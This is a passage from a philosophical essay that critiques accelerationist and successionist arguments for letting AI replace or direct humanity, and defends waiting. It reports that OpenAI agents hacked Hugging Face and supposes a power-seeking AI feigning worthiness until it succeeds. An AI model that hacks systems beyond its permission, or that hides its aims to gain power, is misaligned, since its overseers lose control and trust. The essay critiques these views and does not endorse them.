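Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". The basic relation compares a path with its reverse, so it can show that a change is hard to undo without showing that it was more likely than a completely different change from the same starting point. Marsh also describes a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England of a toy chemical system. Absorbing a lot of work pushed the system into lasting changes, but these left it worse at absorbing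 work.

That result fits poorly with the claim that matter evolves to capture ever more energy. Dissipative adaptation concerns the energy a system absorbed on its way to a state, and the system may end up in an arrangement that the energy source barely disturbs. The equations also describe a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, so they don't apply to the universe as a whole, which has no surroundings.

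### From replicators to intelligence

According to the *Notes*, life replicates because more living things turn free energy into entropy faster. That reverses the usual explanation, in which organisms are common because their ancestors left more offspring than their rivals, and energy is one of the things they needed to reproduce. Releasing energy faster also doesn't make something a more advanced form of life, since a forest fire can release in an afternoon energy that trees took a century to store.

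Dissipation does seem to matter to evolution in a more modest way. *A thermodynamic threshold for Darwinian evolution* (2021) derives a limit on how small a difference in fitness natural selection can act on. For one self-replicating RNA molecule, under conditions like those in living things, the limit is about 0.6 percent. Selection can act on smaller differences when replicators dissipate more free energy. But the limit doesn't determine which traits are fitter, so it can't show that evolution is heading towards greater intelligence.

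Intelligence helps some animals to find food, avoid danger and take over new habitats, but the argument in the *Notes* depends on the much bolder claim that higher forms of intelligence will win in general. Phytoplankton have no brains, but Perunov and colleagues point out that they flourish in the same ocean as blue whales by completely different means, and that it makes no sense to ask which is fitter there, since they depend on each other. AI companies may be under pressure from customers and investors to build more intelligent systems, but one can study that pressure without thermodynamics.

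### Fisher's theorem and free markets

The argument about markets rests on a theorem that the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, natural selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the population's genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means the number of offspring a type leaves. In the simplest case, where generations don't overlap and offspring are exactly like their parents, the gain in one generation is the variance in fitness divided by the mean fitness.

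In a population with two equally common types, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with fitness 1.2, mean fitness is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01, and the theorem predicts that mean fitness will rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting offspring gives the same result. A hundred of each type leave 100 and 120 offspring, so the fitter type makes up 120 of the 220, and mean fitness rises to about 1.109. As the fitter type takes over, the variance falls towards zero and the gains stop. Verdon is right that a population without variety can't adapt by selection.

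In the 2023 conversation, Verdon applied this to companies, cultures and products. He said that anyone who wants to go fast has to "embrace variance", and that people who want to slow things down regulate it away. But a population can have a high variance because some of its members are very unfit. Replacing the type with fitness 1.0 by one with fitness 0.2 raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.25. The mean then improves by 0.36 in a single generation, but only from 0.70 to 1.06, which is below the original population's starting mean.

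The theorem also doesn't show whether the fitter types are good in any other sense. For a company, the nearest thing to leaving offspring is surviving and growing. A chemical plant that saves money by dumping its waste into a river does well by that measure until somebody stops it. Other plants may copy it, and Fisher's arithmetic would then describe the spread of dumping. A law against dumping changes which plants are fit, but it may not reduce variety, since engineers can compete to find cheap ways of cleaning the water. An unregulated company, however, can reduce variety by buying its rivals. The analogy with organisms is loose because companies don't inherit traits the same way and can change completely under a new manager.

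Verdon has a better argument against central control that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. The *Notes* point out that regulators work from simple models of a society too complicated for anyone to observe fully, that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can ruin the whole system. In the conversation, he gave the example of COVID. China imposed one policy everywhere, while American states tried different ones and, in his view, found a good balance between health and the economy sooner. The *Notes* also support Balaji Srinivasan's network states because many small jurisdictions could each try their own rules.

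Experiments of this kind work when failures stay local and others survive to learn from them. Verdon accepted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" as well as upside. That trade-off is sensible for phone apps, and probably for most laws. But if one failed experiment with superintelligence could kill everyone, no other population would be left to keep adapting. Verdon's argument that society is too complex to predict and steer also gives him less reason to be confident that going faster will turn out well.

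Verdon answered that people who want to slow AI down are really after control. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" had alarmed Bayeslord, who understood it to recommend worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government as protection against dangerous technology. This is a serious worry, and someone who thinks tyranny is more likely than an AI catastrophe has a reason to oppose many controls on AI. But it's a judgement about politics, and its merit doesn't depend on England's work on replicators.

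### The "will of the universe"

Even if the first six steps were all true, it wouldn't follow that people should help. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how, and the *Notes* do this openly at step 7. A reader's comment beneath them illustrates the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for it to consume her. He then spends the appointment explaining how the nitrogen in her body will nourish younger organisms. Everything he says about nitrogen might be true, but it wouldn't justify refusing to treat her.

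Verdon could fill the gap by adding a value. The *Notes* comes close to this in one passage, which says that to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life", we should find energy beyond the solar system and ways for minds to run on other materials. This is a reasonable inference for someone who wants life to last, since most free energy lies outside the solar system. But the argument then depends on that value, which could also support other conclusions. Someone who cares about life could want to use free energy slowly so that it lasts, or want machines to explore the galaxy on people's behalf. Entropy is an odd goal, since it is highest when no free energy remains and nothing can live.

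Verdon said in the 2023 conversation that thinking about heat death, the end state in which the universe has no free energy left, can make a physicist feel that nothing matters. He said that understanding the forces that produced life and intelligence had pulled him out of that feeling. This probably explains the religious tone of some e/acc writing better than the equations do. The idea helped him, but that doesn't make it a guide to AI policy.

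The *Notes* also appeal to ancestry by arguing that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots. This is true, but we are bound to approve of the process that made us, and whatever had evolved instead would approve of the process that made it. Accepting that something new may branch off also doesn't mean agreeing to let it replace you. The early apes didn't have to vanish for humans to appear, and their other descendants still live in the forests of Africa and Asia.

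It is also unclear why an inevitable process needs a movement. If the universe exponentially favours more capable civilisations, regulators and effective altruists, as products of that universe, can't hold the process back for long. One possible answer is that the trend is certain only over very long periods, and that people can bring the benefits forward. The *Notes* say only that an adaptive system would beat a static one "on sufficiently long timescales". Marxists gave a similar answer when people asked why an inevitable revolution needed a party.

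That answer is consistent, but it loses most of the support that physics seemed to give the argument. The case for hurrying then depends on how the harm from delay compares with the added danger of haste, which thermodynamics can't determine. Verdon himself doesn't seem to think success is guaranteed. He said in 2023 that if the culture was too hostile to technology, humanity would never reach the stars.

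### Would unconscious minds lose out?

Verdon wants consciousness to spread, so he cares what kind of minds inherit the universe. He could regard an intelligent civilisation in which nobody felt anything as a disaster. The *Notes* dismiss this danger in one line, on the grounds that "zombie" forms of higher intelligence would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones.

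The meaning of the claim depends on how "zombie" is defined. Philosophers often use the word for a being that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experiences. It would take in the same energy, give off the same heat and behave in the same way, so it couldn't be at a physical disadvantage. Verdon presumably means something looser, an intelligent system that works differently and happens not to be conscious. Whether such systems would lose is a question for experiment. The formula of Perunov and colleagues doesn't help answer it, because it has terms for entropy, barriers and heat but none for experience.

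The best evidence for Verdon's view is that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful, or at least accompanied something useful. But it may only have been the most efficient way for a brain made of neurons to do certain jobs. Engineers work with different materials and constraints, and they can copy an ability such as playing chess without copying how a person does it. The *Notes* also assume that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence reaches a certain scale, which would make unconscious superintelligence impossible, but they give no argument for this.

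The whole case for being relaxed about AI successors depends on this unproven claim. If Verdon is wrong, the fastest possible growth could produce the universe he doesn't want, without anyone in it noticing.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen published his techno-optimist manifesto. Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that delaying technology is harmful. He points out that the two world wars and the Great Leap Forward appear as dips on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are much larger. He thinks that delaying technology in general by even ten years would be extremely harmful.

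But Buterin thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that other technologies do. He argues that people have to choose these deliberately because maximising profit won't select them. He calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He has in mind defences such as physical protection, protection against disease, cybersecurity and ways of coping with false information.

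Cleaning the air in public buildings is a good example of what d/acc would speed up. It protects people from a new virus before anyone has identified it, and it doesn't help anyone build one. A business may still spend too little on it, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay, such as the families of its customers. Verdon's competitive market would undervalue clean air for the same reason it would tolerate the polluted river.

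D/acc starts from values that Buterin states, rather than deriving them from physics, and asks which inventions would serve them. But defensive inventions are hard to separate from offensive ones. Software that finds security holes for a company to fix can also find them for a thief, and research on how a virus escapes a vaccine is useful to both defenders and attackers. Somebody has to decide which projects count as defensive, and Verdon's doubts about central planners apply to that person too. Buterin's preference for decentralised technology partly answers this objection, since many funders and engineers can make these choices separately.

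Polls that Buterin ran suggest that fear of concentrated power doesn't have to lead to e/acc. He asked people whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would rather let one party monopolise it or delay it by ten years. On three platforms, with three different candidates for the monopolist, respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay. Buterin's followers are hardly typical of the public, but many of them probably share Verdon's suspicion of people who want control, and that suspicion made them more willing to wait.

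Buterin considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies and worth unique care. He asks whether people would want to live in a future with superintelligent AI, even if they survived. Better locks and filters might not help much against something far more intelligent than the people who designed them. He tentatively suggests merging with AIs as a possible path to a good future.

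## The moral case for an AI successor

Physics can't tell people whether to welcome an AI successor, so anyone who wants one needs a moral argument. The strongest has four premises:

1. A being matters morally because of its mental capacities, such as feeling, thinking and caring about others. Its species and the material it runs on are irrelevant.
2. AI could have those capacities to the same degree as humans, or to a greater one.
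3. An impartial agent should prefer the future with more of what matters.
4. Keeping humans in charge would leave the future with less of it.

If all four premises are true, an impartial agent should prefer a future that AI directs. Many people already accept something close to the first and third. They think it is wrong to torture a dog because the dog can suffer, and they would think less of a judge who favoured his cousins. An AI could direct civilisation and leave people alone, so the argument doesn't imply that humans should die out. That conclusion requires a further premise, that machines would make better use of the land, energy and materials that people live on.

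"More of what matters" could mean that AIs would have better lives, or that each AI would count for more than a person because it was more capable. On the second reading, some people would also count for more than others, because people differ in ability too. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes the bioethicist Julian Savulescu as accepting that, on a view of this sort, smarter people "DO have more of a right to live". Anyone who finds that unacceptable would do better to base the case on better lives.

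### Better lives in place of ours

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes the most careful moral case for an AI successor. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including the ability to fall in love or enjoy a mathematical proof, and that leaving out human vices will be fairly easy. Evolution shaped people to survive, whether or not they were happy, so they age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly, but a designer could build minds without these traits.

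Shiller then has to explain why we would owe anything to creatures who don't exist yet, and he starts with a case most people agree about. Suppose we go on heating the planet because it is profitable. Over a century, our choice changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed if we had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off, yet what we did seems wrong. Shiller infers that we have reasons to care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. And if it is wrong to lower the well-being of whoever comes next, it is hard to see why we would have no reason to raise it. He concludes that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if this changes who those generations are.

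The last step is the easiest to resist. Knowingly conceiving a child who will live in agony seems terrible, but a couple who decide against having a happy child seem to wrong nobody. Shiller replies that almost every large policy does some good and some harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we would have to reject nearly all of them. That shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count for enough to justify ending a species.

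Savulescu thinks that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller applies the same reasoning to the choice between human and artificial children, and it favours an artificial child if that child would have the better life. An artificial child might also need far fewer resources, since it wouldn't eat and so wouldn't require farmland. Shiller accepts that a life without obstacles could be meaningless, but he points out that designers could choose the obstacles too, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the ideal amount of misery. He doubts that medicine could improve existing humans as much, because nobody designed the human body to be easy to repair.

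Shiller concludes that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race", but without force or suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be "the good and decent thing", but doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to do it. He also admits that readers may take the conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false.

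Daniel Faggella says a "worthy successor" must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, meaning that it keeps remaking itself and opening up new kinds of experience and value. He wants to see the growth of "potentia", his word for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going. He thinks human happiness and love are a tiny part of what is possible. As Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he told the Wall Street Journal that humans would not be the permanent home of all moral value.

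Faggella's case depends on both traits, consciousness and self-renewal. A computer virus that never stopped finding new ways to spread would do well on self-renewal, but nobody would want it to inherit the universe. Requiring consciousness rules out the virus, but the two traits together don't rule out a conscious tyrant that is always inventing new experiences, some of them tortures. Faggella might reply that such a being would lack moral value. Moral value would then have to involve something besides consciousness and self-renewal, such as kindness, and he would need to add it to his list.

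### Heirs by fate and by descent

Richard Sutton's case begins with a prediction. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and gave four reasons. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

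The first reason is weaker than it looks, because governments that agreed about very little still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth fits the history of humans and other apes, but it fits human politics badly, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if all four are right, they don't settle when succession will happen or what the successors will be like, so people would still have reason to try to influence both.

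Sutton therefore needs a separate reason to be pleased, and he finds it in the history of the universe, which he divides into four great stages that produced stars, planets, life and finally designed beings. Until now, he says, the interesting things in the world have been replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, make intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers who understood intelligence could change minds deliberately, and the minds they made could design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this fourth stage. In a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

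Present AI, however, isn't designed in Sutton's sense. Engineers choose a training method and a large amount of data, but often can't explain why the resulting system does what it does. Patel similarly said that the entities gaining power would be ones "we don't fully understand". He accepted Sutton's four reasons, but compared the call to welcome change to Russia before the revolution, when someone tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming. Sutton agreed that succession could go well or badly, but he sounded less cautious in a talk reported by the National University of Singapore, where he called the outcome "an unalloyed good".

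In a 2023 essay quoted in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and that an instinct to fight one's descendants because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake". He argued that natural selection favours those who favour their descendants, even when those descendants are very different from them.

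But natural selection works on instincts through genes, and an AI has none of our genes. Hanson answers in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that DNA was only a temporary way of encoding what people pass on. AIs already inherit as much of our culture as they can, and they will inherit more. This is true, but it changes the argument. If descent means carrying on a culture, we can no longer appeal to evolution to decide whom to favour, because our instincts about children evolved to spread genes. Human children also inherit the culture, so Hanson has shown at most that AIs are among our heirs. A reader commented on the essay that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants, and are instead attached to particular people, and to humanity because of what humans share.

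Hanson also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on evolution. After recording conversations with more than a dozen people who disagree about AI risk, he concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of their differences was how far each of them "others" the AIs, or treats them as an opposing side. This may describe some people well, but it works as a criticism only if AIs would be no more dangerous than future humans. If they would be more dangerous, people could be wary of them for that reason rather than out of prejudice.

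### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Critics of our treatment of animals use the word "speciesism" for favouring one's own species, by analogy with racism and sexism. Successionists make the same charge against people who favour humans over AI, and Larry Page of Google reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for it. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, told the Wall Street Journal of a feeling among AI researchers that people who put humans first have caught "a reprehensible mind virus". He added that few people believe this, though some of them are influential.

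The best-known defence of favouring humans is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lecture "The Human Prejudice". In a summary in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that the comparison between favouring humans and racism rests on "a deep misconception", which involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

As Grau explains it, Williams starts from the idea that the universe doesn't rank anything. Humans aren't important to it, but they are important to us, and Williams thinks this is enough to justify our concern for one another. Critics reply that certain capacities should matter instead, such as reason or the ability to suffer. Williams asks why those and not others. If the critics answer that we value them, then we also value human beings, so the critics have no better justification. If they answer that a world with more reason in it is simply better, they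 are again supposing that reason is "being cheered on by the universe". This bears directly on Sutton, who asked Patel to "take the point of view of the universe".

Williams pressed the point with a story about aliens who are wiser than we are and conclude that the universe would be better without some of our peculiarities, or without us. He suspected that people who care only about capacities would have to collaborate with the aliens. He thought the rest of us could resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might defend its way of life against an empire that wanted to absorb it. Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for defending animals, replied that if a fair and well-informed judge found that only our removal would prevent much greater injustice and misery, we should ignore our tribal instinct and side with what is right. Savulescu answered that people could resist out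 of self-interest. Grau notes that this doesn't help Savulescu much, since Williams was asking whether they could resist with a clear conscience.

Many racists also claim to feel loyalty to their own kind. Williams saw two differences between racism and loyalty to humans. Racists who try to justify themselves usually offer reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, that turn out to be excuses. People who say "it's a human being" offer no further reason and don't seem to be hiding one. Oppressed groups also eventually speak for themselves and demand equality, which other animals will never do. Savulescu objected that a racist could drop the excuses and appeal to bare loyalty. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, so an imaginary racist doesn't refute him. But real racists have sometimes appealed to bare loyalty, and their conduct was no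 better for it, so the lack of an excuse can't be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable.

The second difference supports Williams's argument less strongly for AI than for animals. An AI could speak for itself, ask why its suffering should count for less, and understand the answer. If the only answer were that it isn't human, the AI would have the kind of complaint that oppressed people have had.

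Jeff McMahan makes a more useful distinction in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor. A special relationship can give someone a stronger reason to help, so a parent should rescue their own child before a stranger's, but it doesn't make killing a stranger less wrong. McMahan adds that ties vary in strength, and he considers shared species a weak one, like shared race. He was arguing about meat, but the distinction applies to AI too. Loyalty to humans wouldn't make it acceptable to torment a conscious machine. But because a machine that nobody builds isn't a victim, such loyalty could still allow people to spend their resources on their own children rather than on making artificial ones.

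Opponents of succession also do not have to rely on shared species membership, which is a weak tie, because nearly everyone who would lose out has parents, friends or children. McMahan himself counts the tie between parent and child among the strongest.

Savulescu also imagined discovering that half the people we know run on silicon. He thought we probably wouldn't mind very much, and took this as evidence that species doesn't matter. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but thinks the reason is that these people would still be human in the everyday sense, which has never depended on chemistry. By that standard, a machine that had grown up among people and shared their lives might become one of us too. Williams's loyalty could then extend to some artificial beings, though probably not to a superintelligence that had only recently emerged from a data centre.

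The first premise therefore seems right that consciousness is enough to make a being matter. A conscious AI would have claims on us whatever it was made of. But the premise leaves out relationships, which give people further reasons to care about particular beings, and most of us think those reasons are respectable.

### The brilliant successor that feels nothing

If machines spread across the galaxy, proved theorems that no human could follow and filled whole planets with music, but never felt anything, nobody would enjoy the music or be proud of the theorems.

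On Shiller's view, replacing humanity with unconscious machines would be a catastrophe, because there would be no well-being. Faggella would call the machines unworthy. Sutton's position is less clear. He told the Wall Street Journal that humans are "the most interesting part of the universe right now" but may not always be, and that their ending "would be OK" if they were keeping the universe from being the best it could be. Unconscious machines could be more complex than people and achieve more, but nobody would be there to find them interesting, and it is unclear what would make their universe the best one. Similarly, Landymore notes that successionists treat humanity as expendable but also give it an important role in the cosmos as the stepping stone to something better, without explaining why the cosmos should need one.

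Verdon thinks evolution would favour conscious machines over unconscious ones, but he gives no good reason. Shiller has a better argument. Artificial parts already copy some of the work that neurons do. If neurons control everything we do, the right artificial structure should act as we do. We believe that other animals have experiences because they behave as we do and similar processes in their heads cause that behaviour, and we should apply the same reasoning to machines.

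This is a good reason to believe a machine that copies a brain part by part, but a much weaker reason to believe a chatbot. A system that has learned from billions of sentences by people who were happy, lonely or in pain will produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. Its behaviour resembles ours, but the process behind it may not. The systems that companies are building are far closer to the chatbot than to the copied brain.

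Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious. He rightly warns opponents against relying on that doubt alone, since a better theory of the mind might remove it. People could mistreat AIs on an enormous scale if they refuse to believe that conscious AIs are conscious, and everything of value could disappear if people step aside for AIs that aren't. People can guard against both mistakes by treating AIs decently and keeping humans around, whereas replacing humans before we know the answer would mean betting that AIs are conscious.

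### The happy successor with alien values

Now suppose we could be certain that the successors feel more joy than any human ever has. They feel it while polishing glass spheres, which is all they want to do. They have no friends or jokes, and when one of them breaks down, the others carry on without noticing. They convert one planet after another into spheres.

If only the amount of happiness matters, this future could be better than ours. A few people will accept that, but most will think something has gone badly wrong, even though nobody is suffering. Those who think so must believe either that it matters what the happiness is about or that love and curiosity have value of their own. Either way, a rich mind wouldn't make a successor worthy unless it also cared about some of the right things.

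Shiller imagines machines that are "deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise, good-humored", all qualities we admire in people. He also accepts that something would be lost if Earth held nothing but identical happy creatures. So his case is for successors who are better than us by our own standards. Somebody would have to give them those standards, which is what alignment is, or a large part of it. Yet some of the successionists at Faggella's symposium thought it was wrong even to try to align machines with human values.

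They might say that a superintelligence would discover better values on its own. Sutton's doubts about morality make this hard to rely on. When Patel suggested giving AIs prosocial values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values everyone could agree on. Without such values, more intelligence won't necessarily lead a machine to the right ones. If they do exist, people should be able to name a few and teach those first.

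Hanson's reply, which is harder to answer, is that over thousands of years human descendants would also come to value things we'd find bizarre, and hardly anybody proposes to prevent that. One difference is that each human generation brings up the next and argues with it, so changes nobody can live with tend to fail. But slow change could still end with the glass spheres. The consistent response is to worry about changes in human values as well, as Patel did when he told Sutton that Nazis were human too, and that we wouldn't willingly hand power to a generation of them.

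### The people already here

An impartial agent might prefer the future with the successors in it, but that doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring it about. Suppose a family of six would get far more out of your house than you do. An impartial observer might prefer that they had it, but they still can't throw you out. Being impartial also means counting your interests, and most moral views give you some claims that don't depend on whether somebody else would be happier in your place.

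Williams went further and attacked the idea of an impartial observer. He thought anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it "an unendurable nightmare" and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both answered that such an observer would feel the happiness as well. Grau defends Williams with the passage in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. The comparison is moving, but a person can judge that one future is better than another without feeling everybody's pain, as a health minister does when choosing between two vaccines. Williams's attack therefore doesn't refute the third premise. The example of the house is more damaging, because it applies even if the observer is right.

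Shiller respects the claims of living people by ruling out force. His plan for human extinction therefore depends on nearly everyone choosing not to have human children, and he allows that people may have a right to refuse. If one small community kept having large families, its descendants could repopulate the Earth in a few centuries.

Shiller also has to show that the change would do little harm to living people. They would keep their lives, but many of them care about things they want to outlast them, such as a family, a language or a cure they won't live to see. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives Shiller some support. It argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that human-like lives continue after we die. But this argument supports having artificial offspring in addition to human ones, and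 gives no reason to stop having human children. A machine that felt nothing, or whose only aim was to polish spheres, could also hardly carry on a human life's work.

Consent is an even greater problem when AI takes charge, because people can't opt out of an AI that runs the world the way a couple can decide against having a robot child. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. But he also claims that succession is inevitable because humanity has no common view and nobody who can speak for it. These positions are hard to reconcile, since without someone to speak for humanity, nobody can agree to succession on its behalf.

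Even a worldwide vote might not solve this. People who lose a democratic vote put up with decisions they hate partly because they can win next time. A permanent transfer of authority would take that chance away from the losers and from everybody born later, including the children of people who voted in favour.

### Would humans in charge waste the future?

The fourth premise gets less attention than the others, and it may be the weakest. Humans could stay in charge without preventing good artificial lives, for example by creating digital minds, giving them rights and leaving them alone. Shiller thinks people get in the way because they use up land and energy. That is true on a crowded planet, but Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If successors could live in space, as Moravec and Schmidhuber expected, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to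 people. Shiller himself says that we could keep a token number of humans for the sake of diversity, and on a cosmic scale eight billion would be a token number.

A defender could answer that the real waste would come from human control, because frightened and quarrelsome people would stop better minds from doing what they can. Sutton makes a similar argument. As BetaKit reports in *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He thinks the politics of AI is like the politics of people, and that control based on fear is bad in both. His argument is strong where AIs are roughly as powerful as people. But cooperation usually depends on each side having something to gain or fear from the other, and cooperation between humans and a superintelligence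 might soon stop benefiting both.

The premise also compares actual human government with a hoped-for AI government. Sutton calls the present situation "pretty bad", and says that humanity's track record may be the best there has been but is far from perfect. Shiller's successors are wise and loyal because he assumes that it will be comparatively easy to make them so. But the companies that build AI systems have deadlines, customers and rivals, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face didn't behave as one hopes a successor will. Even if humanity should step aside for the successors Shiller describes, it doesn't follow that it should step aside for the first ones a laboratory builds.

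Faggella would agree, since he wants a *worthy* successor. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, let alone for potentia, and a system seeking power would have every reason to appear worthy until it succeeded.

A mistake here would be permanent, which makes waiting valuable even for someone who likes the idea of a successor. Suppose a future under human direction is worth 1. A successor civilisation would be worth 10 if it turned out well and nothing if it didn't, and the chance of its turning out well is 20 percent. Stepping aside today has an expected value of 0.2 × 10, or 2, which is twice the value of staying in charge. But suppose that people could first find out which kind of successor they had. They would step aside in the good case and stay in the bad one:

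(0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 1) = 2.8

Waiting is then the best choice unless the delay destroys more than about 29 percent of the value at stake (0.8 ÷ 2.8). A successionist can argue that it might, since humanity could wipe itself out in the meantime, as Moravec feared, or a careless rival could build something worse. Those dangers are real, but they would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of knowing.

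The calculation also assumes that people could eventually tell a good successor from a bad one. If they never could, waiting would gain nothing, and the gamble would come out ahead by 2 to 1. But the value of 10 is made up, and a 0.2 percent chance of an imagined value of 1,000 also gives an expected value of 2. Anyone who imagines sufficiently valuable successors could therefore justify almost any risk to the people who exist, which is a reason to distrust the method when that value is so hard to check.

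### When the child may kill the parent

Much of the persuasion in this debate relies on comparing AIs to family. Moravec wrote of "mind children", Hanson writes of descendants, and Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaves, a framing that makes the answer obviously no.

But parents can rely on neighbours, police and courts to help restrain a violent son, and he can't overpower all of them. He also starts out small and takes nearly two decades to grow up, and billions of earlier children have shown roughly what to expect. The makers of a superintelligence would have no earlier example to learn from, and it might be stronger than every institution on Earth soon after it was finished. Parents and their neighbours would want the button if an ordinary three-year-old could kill everyone in town.

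Sutton's question also assumes that the child already exists. Killing a child is a terrible wrong, but deciding not to conceive one isn't. Most of the argument about superintelligence concerns something nobody has built, so a couple thinking about having a baby is a better comparison. Suppose their doctor says there is a more than 10 percent chance that the baby will grow up to kill everyone they know, which is roughly what Anthropic's alignment-science lead has said about AI and humanity over the next decade. They should wait until the doctor can do something about it. Even if they accepted the risk for themselves, they would be wrong to go ahead, because their neighbours haven't agreed to it.

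Parents have always made way for their children, as Hanson might say, but they have done so by growing old and dying, usually with their children at the bedside. In some spider species, the young eat their mother alive. Natural selection does not weed this out, because she leaves more surviving offspring that way, but very few human parents would treat that as a guide to how they should act.

The comparison with parents and children partly holds. If people make a conscious AI, they will be responsible for it in something like the way parents are responsible for a child. They shouldn't create it to suffer or delete it because it has become inconvenient, and they may owe it more freedom as it proves trustworthy. Patel made a similar point when he said that parents should give a child good values but shouldn't plan the child's whole career. Sutton agreed that people try to teach their children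 general principles, but said the children would still come up with values that seemed strange to their parents. People could accept many strange values in an AI, provided it didn't kill them.

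## Longtermist reasoning about digital people and speed

Many longtermists, like people who want an AI successor, think a mind running on a computer could matter as much as a human one. If so, the future might hold far more people than biology alone would allow. Depending on their other beliefs, people can see that prospect as a reason to hurry, to be extremely careful, or not to mind who inherits the future.

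### What a second of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) sets out an argument for settling space quickly, then explains why it fails. The argument is that stars are giving off energy that nobody uses. A civilisation that settled space would use that energy to support people, so every second of delay means that fewer people will ever live.

For people with bodies, Bostrom assumed that an average star could support ten billion. The Virgo Supercluster, the huge collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars:

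10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ people

If a life lasts a century, or about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, each second of delay means 10²³ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹), or about 30 trillion, fewer lives. Bostrom gave a cautious estimate of over ten trillion.

For simulated people, he took an estimate that a planet-sized computer could use a star's energy to carry out 10⁴² operations a second. He assumed that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷:

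10¹³ stars × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ people

Dividing the loss per century by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸ lives lost per second. Bostrom's figure is 10²⁹, roughly three times as many, but the difference hardly matters for numbers this rough. The loss is about a million billion times larger if people run on computers than if they are biological.

Nobody has built a computer anything like this, but Bostrom argued only that the loss is huge even without simulated people. He rejected a much larger estimate because it assumed that a civilisation could make good use of all the energy now going to waste.

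Verdon also wants civilisation to capture the energy of the stars, but Bostrom values that energy for the lives it could support.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* concludes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom reasoned that such a delay would lose only a small fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Someone who read only the first half of the paper would probably become an accelerationist, because if colonizing space a second earlier creates trillions of lives, no ordinary charity can compete with faster technology.

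He didn't show the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the usable future lasts T years, each year in it is equally valuable, and civilisation has a probability p of surviving to enjoy it. A delay of D years that raises the probability by 0.01 breaks even when:

p × T = (p + 0.01) × (T − D)

D = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01)

If the future would last a billion years and humanity's chance of survival is 99%, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. If the chance is 49%, the same increase is worth a delay of up to 20 million years, and a longer future would justify a longer delay. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by one in 100 million.

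The formula doesn't include the number of people per star. Digital people make delay and extinction worse by the same factor, so they give no reason to prefer speed to safety. People who cite trillions of future minds as a reason to race leave out the half of Bostrom's argument that concerns extinction. The paper's title may add to the confusion. The reference article *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss of the whole future, whereas Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay.

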